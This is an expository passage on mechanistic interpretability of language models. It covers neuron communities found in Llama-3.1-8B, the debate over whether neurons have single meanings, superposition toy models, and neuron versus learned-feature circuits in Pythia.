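Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments so far, partly because earlier work had already found tidy mechanisms for similar ones, so we can't infer from them how common small neuron sets are in ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead began by searching Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that are repeatedly influential on the same prompts, and only afterwards asked what those neurons do.

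### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

The search used ten million prompts: half from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million from smaller sources, such as computer code and quiz questions, to target behaviours that they already knew to be neuron-sparse. So the search wasn't entirely free of hand-picking, though the extra prompts were a small share of the total. It works as follows:

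1. On each prompt, score every neuron at the last token by activation times slope, and keep the five highest in each of the first 30 layers.
2. For each pair of neurons, count the prompts on which both made the list.
3. Convert the count to a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds what chance would produce given how often each neuron makes the list.
4. Link the pairs that share at least five prompts and have a z-score of at least 8.
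5. Divide the resulting graph into tightly linked groups, or *communities*, with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks.

To check the first step, Shilov and colleagues looked for the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found using a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 on plain sums, and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

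The z-score accounts for the fact that neurons that often make the list will coincide on many prompts even if they are unrelated. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1 percent of ten million prompts. They would coincide by chance on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a z-score of 8 requires about 1,250 shared prompts. For rare neurons, the minimum count matters more. Two neurons that each make the list on 1,000 prompts would coincide by chance on an average of 0.1 prompts. Just three coincidences would give a z-score of about 9, but the requirement of five shared prompts excludes such pairs.

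The version of Leiden that Shilov and colleagues used looks for the division of the graph that maximises

$$\sum_C \left( w_C - \gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2} \right)$$

where $w_C$ is the total weight of the links inside community $C$ (here, the sum of their z-scores) and $n_C$ is the number of neurons in it. Every pair of members costs $\gamma$, so a community is only worth forming if the average weight between its members exceeds $\gamma$, with missing links counting as zero. A high $\gamma$ gives small, tight groups and a low one gives larger, looser groups. No single value suits every mechanism, so they ran the algorithm at six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results, discarding communities of more than 128 neurons.

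They also removed 17 "always on" neurons. Each made the list on more than 20 percent of prompts, so most of them presumably do some general job. Arora and colleagues had excluded similar neurons by hand, but a fixed cutoff is harder to adjust to get a wanted result. The search excluded the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt. This is a small piece of evidence that neuron-sparsity doesn't hold equally throughout the model.

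### Three tests and the word after "an"

The search relied on estimated effects, so the communities it found are only candidates. Shilov and colleagues tested them by intervention on a further ten million prompts. They set neurons in some set $S$ of the community's layers to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests with the same $S$. The last column of the table gives the results for a community that makes Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an".

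| Test | Neurons set to zero in $S$ | KL divergence needed to pass | Median on prompts ending in "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

If the model was certain of its next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean that the intervention cut the token's probability from 1 to about 0.5, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean a cut to about 0.82. The layer test guards against prompts on which the MLPs in $S$ contribute nothing. On such a prompt, one could delete nearly all their neurons without harm, so any community would look sufficient.

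The "an" community has six neurons between layers 2 and 14, each in a different layer. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", with a probability of 0.33. The altered model still predicts a word with a suitable meaning, and has lost only the rule that the word after "an" should start with a vowel.

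Shilov and colleagues checked the match between community and behaviour in both directions. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which ended in the article "an". They then sampled 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's top token by 0.42 on average, from 0.57. Keeping those six and four "always on" neurons while removing the other 86,006 in those layers changed it by only 0.08. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Exceptions included "to give you an", where the rest of the phrase is enough to predict "example".

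This is better evidence than a high score on a template, because the prompts come from natural text and the search did not target articles. One sentence can describe what the six neurons do as a group, although removing any single one has little effect on the model.

"Sufficient" has a narrow sense here, because the MLPs in the other 26 layers, all the attention blocks and all computation at earlier tokens ran as usual. Those parts presumably supplied the idea that diagnostic services play an important role. Arora and colleagues set a harder test in this respect, since they held every MLP neuron outside their 200 or so agreement neurons at its mean.

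### One prompt in ten

Shilov and colleagues' headline result is that a community passes all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts. This standard is lenient, because the community only has to account for the contribution of one layer in a 32-layer model. Coverage falls slowly as more layers are required. One community accounts for at least four layers together on 8.7 percent of prompts, and for at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Coverage also doesn't depend much on the limit of 128 neurons, since communities of 16 or fewer still explain a layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

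Some of this could be chance. $S$ can be any unbroken run in the list of layers that a community occupies, so a community spread over six layers has 21 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities, a few will pass somewhere even if there is nothing special about which neurons they contain.

Shilov and colleagues addressed this worry with a random baseline. They took the communities that explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons, swapping each only with others from the same layer. Each community kept the same number of neurons from each layer, and each neuron belonged to as many communities as before. They then ran the same tests on the same prompts, and the shuffled communities covered 2.9 percent of them.

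In the body of the paper, Shilov and colleagues compare this figure, rounded to 3 percent, with the 10.3 percent, but the two come from different runs. The shuffled figure comes from a smaller experiment that built its communities from one million prompts and tested them on about 850,000. The real communities in that experiment covered 9.9 percent, so the like-for-like comparison is 9.9 percent against 2.9 percent. The real groups still do more than three times as well as the shuffled ones, so the conclusion holds. Both numbers use the one-layer standard, so the 3 percent can't be subtracted from the figures for four or twelve layers.

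The "random" baseline is also stricter than its name suggests, because it reuses neurons from successful communities. A neuron with a strong enough effect to pass alone in its own layer can still pass when grouped with different neurons. Some of the 2.9 percent may therefore reflect influential single neurons, and the seven-point gap measures what the grouping adds.

The same experiment compared ways of choosing neurons in the first step. Picking the most active neurons, without regard to their effect on the output, produced communities covering only 2.7 percent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Picking neurons by slope alone raised coverage to 6.3 percent. How strongly a neuron fires is evidently a poor guide to which neurons work together on a prediction.

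### What the communities do

To find out what kinds of behaviour the communities support, Shilov and colleagues took the 5,281 that came from $\gamma = 256$ and explained at least ten prompts. For each community, they gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 of the prompts it explained, with Llama's predictions before and after the community was removed. The model assigned each community to a category from a list the researchers had drawn up.

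| Category | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down the word "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a bracket | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing "arch" as "archives" or "archaic" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
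| Retrieval and computation | Copying a name, multiplying | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | A vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Common phrases are the largest class by either count. Both counts matter because a few communities can apply to many sentences, as the grammar communities for articles and agreement do.

When nine neurons for the plural ending are removed, Llama continues "Finally, some NGOs" with "leaders", as if the text had read "some NGO". Without seven others, it can no longer copy a file name mentioned earlier in a passage about malware, and writes "location" instead. A community for multiplication also works on prime factors and on converting kilometres to miles. Two neurons in layer 29 only suppress "fraction" and its variants. When Shilov and colleagues removed these two neurons and gave the model a sentence ending "we could conceivably give", the probability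 of "fractions" rose from 0.21 to 0.74.

That last kind of function is easy to state, but people usually mean something else when they say that a neuron represents a concept. The two neurons seem to correct for other parts of the model that overpredict a word. About a fifth of the communities are of this kind, and for them an explanation like "suppresses the word *fraction*" may be complete.

Retrieval and computation, the categories closest to what people would call reasoning, are rare. They account for 2.9 percent of the prompts that these communities explain, and communities from $\gamma = 256$ explain less than 6 percent of all prompts. So the search found a small group of neurons behind a copied name, a recalled fact or a calculation on fewer than one prompt in 500. This figure is more relevant than 10.3 percent for researchers who hope to use neurons to study deception or planning.

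The labels deserve limited trust. Shilov and colleagues offer the taxonomy as an illustration of possible functions and warn that labels may be wrong or too broad. The labelling model was given only prompts on which the community had already passed, and was told to attend to what changed in the predictions. Each label therefore summarises a community's effect on selected text. Testing whether it describes the community in general requires collecting new prompts that fit the label, which Shilov and colleagues did for "an" but not for most of the other communities.

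### The other nine prompts in ten

The unexplained prompts are weak evidence about Llama, because the search would have missed many small mechanisms even if they were there.

The analysis covered only the last token of each prompt, so it couldn't connect agreement neurons that act at the subject of a sentence to those that act just before the verb. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues note that in "2+5=", some neurons might read the numbers and others, at the equals sign, might add them. At each value of $\gamma$, the algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community, so it must leave a neuron that serves two mechanisms out of one of them. Rare behaviours may also produce too few shared prompts to link the neurons involved.

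Other prompts may have failed the layer test because the MLPs had little effect on the prediction. If attention had already determined the next token, deleting whole layers of neurons at that position would change little, and the prompt would fail whatever those neurons computed.

More searching of the same kind is unlikely to raise coverage much. Coverage was 9.9 percent in one search and 10.3 percent in another that used ten times as many prompts, though this comparison is rough because the test prompts differed. Adding eight more values of $\gamma$ to the original six raised coverage by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The limit on coverage lies in the design of the method or in the model.

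Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model really is uneven. A dedicated group of neurons uses up capacity, but they suggest that it also keeps interference from other functions low, which makes it worthwhile for computations that are frequent and need an exact answer, like closing a bracket. They did not test this idea, and they acknowledge that the unevenness could instead come from their search, which finds frequent behaviours most easily.

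### What a neuron reads

A community links its neurons to an effect on the output but doesn't explain why those neurons were active. The prospects for explaining that looked poor, because Arora and colleagues had needed so many connections between their agreement neurons.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied these connections in GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, using ordinary weights and activations instead of a particular task. In a GPT-2 neuron, the nonlinearity acts on a single sum, which splits up exactly by source:

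$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w \cdot u_s) + b$$

Here $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, $u_s$ is the direction in which source $s$ writes to the residual stream, $c_s$ is how strongly it is writing on this token, $Z$ is the number by which the normalisation divides, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the products $w \cdot u_s$ turn out to be close to zero, so most sources can barely move a given neuron. Knittel and Pfister ranked the sources by how much their contribution varies from token to token:

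$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2 \,\mathrm{Var}(c_s/Z)$$

They then kept the highest-ranked sources and replaced the rest with their averages. A small subset was enough to closely preserve the neuron's activations. With moderate pruning, the model still predicted text about as well as before, even when they did this for the neurons in every layer at once and errors could accumulate. Neurons depended more on nearby layers than on distant ones.

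This fits with the large number of connections that Arora and colleagues found. A hundred thousand connections among a thousand neurons is an average of a hundred each. That is few for one neuron, so one can hope to explain its activity from a short list of inputs, but the whole circuit has far too many connections to read in a diagram.

The ranking can miss sources that act rarely but strongly. A source that adds 10 to the sum on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.01, while one that adds 1 on every second token has a variance of 0.25. The first will rank far below the second, even though it may decide whether the neuron fires on the tokens where it acts. A short list that reproduces a neuron's usual behaviour can therefore omit the cause of an unusual activation, and unusual activations are the main evidence that neurons mix meanings.

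### The claim that networks are already clean

Neuron communities are one part of a more ambitious thesis from Goodfire's researchers. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons have a meaning after all and that the field misread the evidence to the contrary. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now rejects the superposition account, which he had helped propose.

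In his view, a network keeps grouping related things together even when it is short of neurons, and as it learns, a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. He calls this *recursive generalisation*. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only those two would call the neuron polysemantic.

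Cammarata's best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard example of polysemanticity. He now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The description "cat or car" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table but not to a dog's face.

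InceptionV1 also had a last layer in which almost no neuron was easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If this holds up, the neurons were hard to interpret because of the original design, and not as a necessary result of having too few neurons. This is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more kinds of content.

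The evidence here is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two "neuron poles". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes its estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would add two poles to the 90 percent, so the figure overstates how many whole neurons have one main function.

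It also isn't comparable with the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata managed to interpret in GPT-2 XL in 2023, as thezvi points out. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for the same model, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so the entire increase comes from better tools and a different standard for what counts as one meaning. Critics dispute how much each contributed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports.

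One way to settle such a dispute is to test whether a short description of a neuron predicts when it will fire on new text, because a description loose enough to fit anything will predict badly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, and conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small MLPs ("experts") in a layer. According to Shilov and colleagues, the descriptions predict and simulate a neuron's *strong* activations, so there may still be weak activations that fit no description.

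The case for setting weak activations aside rests on a pruning test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that, in every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 percent. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes the work as finding that, for the activations that remain, most neurons have a single grouping of contexts and reasons for firing. There are exceptions, including a neuron for Colorado in which Tigges and colleagues found a rare second mode for "tornado".

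Unlike the sparsity of the "an" community, this sparsity means that most neurons can be idle on any one token, but hundreds in each layer are still needed, and these change from token to token. It also seems to vary considerably between models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 percent in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. But the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a full explanation of any one prediction has more parts in larger models.

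*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides some support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. Its automatic description doesn't mention the name. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

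They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally relate to the fact. This may be why Shilov and colleagues found so few communities for retrieval. Facts could be readable in neurons but spread across many of them, and a search for small decisive groups would then miss them.

Hindustan Times reports another reservation from Nanda, which would apply even if most of these descriptions are right. Researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they have missed nothing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could serve a quite different purpose when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

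## Why a neuron that carries a task may still be a mixture

The feature view starts from the idea that a model has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and its training text mentions far more people, places and phrases than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, although their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. If a model represents each such thing as a feature, some neurons have to represent several features. One of these neurons could still carry nearly all of the measured effect on a task that involves only one of its features.

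### When sharing is worth the interference

To find out when features share, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew exactly which features there were. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. A feature is usually absent (strength 0) and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to restore it:

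$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by a fixed *importance*. In a language model, a feature's importance would correspond to how much it helps predict text.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if features are common. As features get rarer, it stores more than $m$ of them in overlapping directions, and the less important ones overlap first.

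The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both as $h = x_1 - x_2$. If it stores both, a positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. The ReLU removes negative values, so the network recovers each feature without error when the other is absent. When both are present, they partly cancel.

Suppose that each feature is present with probability $p$, and that the first has importance 1 and the second importance $I$. If we set $b$ to zero for simplicity, the expected losses are:

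| What the network stores | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Only the first feature | $I\,p/3$ |
| Only the second feature | $p/3$ |
| Both, in one dimension | $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ |

Leaving a feature out causes an error whenever that feature is present, so the loss grows with $p$, the probability that it is present. Sharing a dimension causes an error only when both features are present, so the loss grows with $p^2$ and becomes the smallest of the three options once features are rare enough. If the second feature has a tenth of the importance of the first, sharing gives the lowest loss when $p$ is below about 0.18. Above that, the loss is lower if the network drops the second feature and gives the first its own dimension. When Elhage and colleagues varied rarity and importance in trained networks, they found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

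The numbers in $h$ aren't neurons in the sense used here, because no nonlinearity acts on them. But the pattern was similar in networks with real neurons. In one experiment, 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs of decreasing importance. When the inputs were often nonzero, each neuron served a single input, and when they were rarely nonzero, many inputs shared neurons. At intermediate frequencies, the same network contained both dedicated and shared neurons, and the dedicated ones tended to serve the most important inputs.

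Many of the shared neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Tigges and colleagues found that short descriptions predict a neuron's strong activations, but superposition would also lead us to expect this. Their pruning test is a better reply to the feature view, because it suggests that the weaker activations contribute little in the model they studied.

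That model is also a favourable case for finding clean neurons. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, and Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that this would reduce superposition. Clean neurons in such a model are therefore weaker evidence that Llama-3.1-8B, where every token passes through every neuron, has them too.

### Two neurons and three features

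A small network shows how a shared neuron can pass a patching test perfectly. Two neurons, $a$ and $b$, hold three binary features. The first feature sets the neurons to $(1,0)$, the second to $(1,1)$ and the third to $(0,1)$, and the contributions add if several features are present. The next layer reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and the third as $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$.

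| Features present | $a$ | $b$ | Reading of $f_1$ | Reading of $f_2$ | Reading of $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f_1$ and $f_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network recovers any single feature exactly but makes errors when features coincide. The worst error is in the last row, where $f_1$ and $f_3$ are present and the network outputs $f_2$ instead. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.03 percent of inputs. In exchange for these errors, the network can recover a third feature, which it would otherwise miss on 1 percent of inputs.

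Suppose a researcher studies a task in which $f_1$ is either present or absent and the other two features never occur. Neuron $b$ is 0 on every prompt. Patching $a$ from 1 to 0 lowers the reading of $f_1$ from 1 to 0, which is 100 percent of the effect. The circuit containing only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, the best possible scores. The researcher would naturally call $a$ the neuron for $f_1$.

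But $a$ is just as active for $f_2$. Setting $a$ to zero on an input that contains only $f_2$ changes the activations to $(0,1)$, which the network decodes as $f_3$. So zeroing $a$ to delete $f_1$ can also turn one unrelated feature into another. Looking only at strong activations wouldn't help, because $a$ is 1 for both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

More prompts from the same task wouldn't help either. A second network, in which $a$ is dedicated to $f_1$, could have the same activations on this task, and patching $a$ with any value that occurs on the task would have the same effect in both networks. A researcher could tell them apart only by trying an input with $f_2$ or patching in a value that doesn't occur on the task. For example, doubling $a$ to 2 while $b$ is 0 switches on the reading of $f_2$ in the first network, but the researcher would notice this only by measuring more than the output for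 $f_1$.

The problem may be worse in trained networks, because the features that share neurons are not random. Interference between features is harmless if they never occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two groups of features, where features in the same group tended to occur together. The directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. Features that excluded each other tended to overlap.

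If language models are similar, a narrow task will tend to show little interference between features. The prompts for subject-verb agreement contain features that regularly occur together, such as a plural noun and the start of a relative clause, and these would hardly interfere with each other. The other features on the same neurons would seldom appear in such sentences, and might relate to computer code or another alphabet. Both the neuron view and the feature view therefore predict little interference on one task, so finding it doesn't favor either view. Elhage and colleagues raise a similar problem for safety research, where an analysis that works on one narrow kind of text gives little assurance about all the others.

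The main objection to this argument is that it comes from toy models. Researchers infer superposition in large models rather than observing it directly. In a toy model, the experimenter chose the features and can list them all, but nobody has such a list for Llama. Elhage and colleagues find it very unclear how much of their toy-model results carries over to real networks. Their best evidence that the results carry over is that the toy models reproduce patterns seen in real neurons, including the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic ones, but polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition.

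The shortage also depends on what counts as a feature. A model could represent a living female footballer with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a single meaning. Combinations like this let 459,000 neurons distinguish far more than 459,000 things. So the capacity argument makes it likely that rare features share neurons, but it can't show that any particular neuron is shared.

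### Word pairs and languages in Pythia

The best early evidence from real language models is in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons, so setting $k$ to 1 picks out the neuron that best indicates a property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven of the openly released Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured neurons after the nonlinearity.

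Gurnee and colleagues used probes to look for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. To detect "prime factors", a neuron had to respond to the phrase but not to either word paired with a different one. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

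For instance, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who tested this neuron only on "prime factors" and similar phrases would have thought it was dedicated, just like neuron $a$ in the two-neuron network. Someone who read only its top 20 examples would have mistaken it for a neuron about German words.

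A model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, some of them more strongly, but these other phrases generally differ between the three. The neurons' summed activation is therefore higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else the researchers observed. This works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at each token, so two word-pair features never occur at the same position.

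This is closer to a direct observation of superposition than anything in the toy models, though it still involves an inference. A probe shows that the sum of three activations identifies the phrase, but not that later layers use the sum. Gurnee and colleagues concede that probing offers limited insight into causation, but they also have evidence from the weights. In their idealised account, neurons that detect many phrases in superposition need large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that a partial match doesn't activate them. Neurons with this combination are concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the layers in every model they examined.

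In the middle layers, they found neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single feature. They had expected some neurons to be dedicated to the general context of a passage, such as its language, because knowing the context helps predict almost every token and is therefore worth protecting from interference. Using probes, they found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

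Setting one of these neurons to zero made predictions worse in the matching context and barely affected other contexts, which is good evidence that the neuron is specific to that context. Removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has about 524,000. The size of a neuron's effect therefore doesn't show whether it has one clear meaning or several.

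Even for these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues claim only that they *seem* to have one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, which could count as an exception or as part of the same meaning. A random sample would probably never include a second trigger that occurs once in a hundred million tokens. Another of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test compared titles with random tokens, which include too few headings to affect the score.

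If Llama resembles Pythia, how likely a neuron is to be a mixture depends on its layer and the kind of feature it detects. An early-layer neuron that seems to detect a particular phrase is probably shared with other features, while a middle-layer neuron that tracks something common, like grammatical number, is more likely to be dedicated to it. Many of the agreement neurons that Arora and colleagues examined in Llama are of this second kind, which gives some support to the neuron view on that task.

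### Rating neurons and learned features

The argument for learned features requires both that neurons are mixtures and that learned features are easier to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested the second claim in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations at eight billion points in text and focused on one with 4,096 learned features. They used activations after the nonlinearity, so their comparison involves neurons in the sense used here.

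Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team rate 162 neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. To avoid judging units only by their strongest examples, they divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges from zero to the maximum and drew examples from all of them. The rater formed an explanation of what the unit responded to and scored each range separately, 412 ranges in all. The scores reflected how confident the rater was in the explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely.

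The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median activation range for learned features scored 12, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit promotes. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for learned features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

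The absolute scores depend on one rater and on the tools available in 2023. A neuron that scores 0 may still have a simple description, as Cammarata's revised estimate for GPT-2 XL illustrates. The comparison between the two kinds of unit is more reliable, because the rater applied the same standard to both without knowing which was which. But a shortage of neurons should be most severe in a layer with only 512 of them, so the gap between the two kinds of unit could be smaller in a model the size of Llama.

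Examining neurons individually can miss a feature that is spread across several of them. Bricken and colleagues found a learned feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activate the feature, 81 percent are Arabic script, rising to 98 percent among strong activations. They found only one neuron with any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. The feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

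Different languages rarely occur at the same point in a text, so one would expect their features to share a neuron. The contrast with Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron also fits the capacity argument, since even the smallest Pythia model has more than 20 times as many neurons as this model. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways.

In the same work, Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be mixed for a reason other than superposition. They tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

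They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, which gives an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. So training favours the mixed neuron. In this example no dictionary could separate A from B afterwards, because the neuron has the same value for both. Some neurons may therefore be permanently mixed, in which case learned features wouldn't solve the problem.

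### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

Marks and colleagues measured how many units Pythia-70M needs for subject-verb agreement, which neither the probes nor the ratings did. They used the four templates that Arora and colleagues later borrowed. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs and on the residual stream, and ranked all the learned features by their estimated effect. They then ranked the neurons in the same way, by which they meant the coordinates of those vectors.

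Fewer than 100 learned features were enough to explain most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Similarly, ablating a few features removed the model's ability to do the task, but getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

The feature circuits relied partly on nodes that aren't features, because everything an SAE failed to reconstruct could count as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such a node, a vector with many dimensions, can't fairly be compared to a single neuron. When they removed these nodes for the attention blocks and MLPs, the circuits got somewhat worse, and when they removed those for the residual stream, performance dropped severely. The circuit they interpreted in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it isn't one of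 the small circuits that explain most of the behaviour.

Later work has mostly closed the gap in size. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in Llama after switching to hidden activations and a better ranking method. *RelP* reports more faithful neuron circuits with the new ranking even in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B capture the main channel for agreement, and that this circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia.

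The Pythia-1B study also followed the circuit through training. The model learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training and stayed good at it, but the circuit kept reorganising and becoming sparser. So the number of neurons behind a behaviour can change while the behaviour stays much the same.

These counts don't bear directly on whether neurons are mixtures. A small circuit shows that the model doesn't spread the task over many neurons, but those neurons may have other functions too. In the two-neuron network, the smallest possible circuit is a shared neuron. The original result has a similar limit, because a feature could be spread over 1,500 coordinates just by running diagonally to them, even if no other feature used them. So the strongest numerical argument against neurons is now much weaker, but the reply to it doesn't establish that neurons have single meanings.

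Another experiment by Marks and colleagues is more relevant because it measured what else changed when they ablated features or neurons. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. Marks and colleagues found 67 learned features behind its decisions, examined what each one responded to, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. They also used labelled examples to find the 55 features and the 55 neurons with the largest effect on predicting gender, and ablated each set separately. The table gives the accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where a classifier that ignored gender would score 50 percent at predicting gender.

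| What they ablated | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 features with the largest effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 features that a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% |

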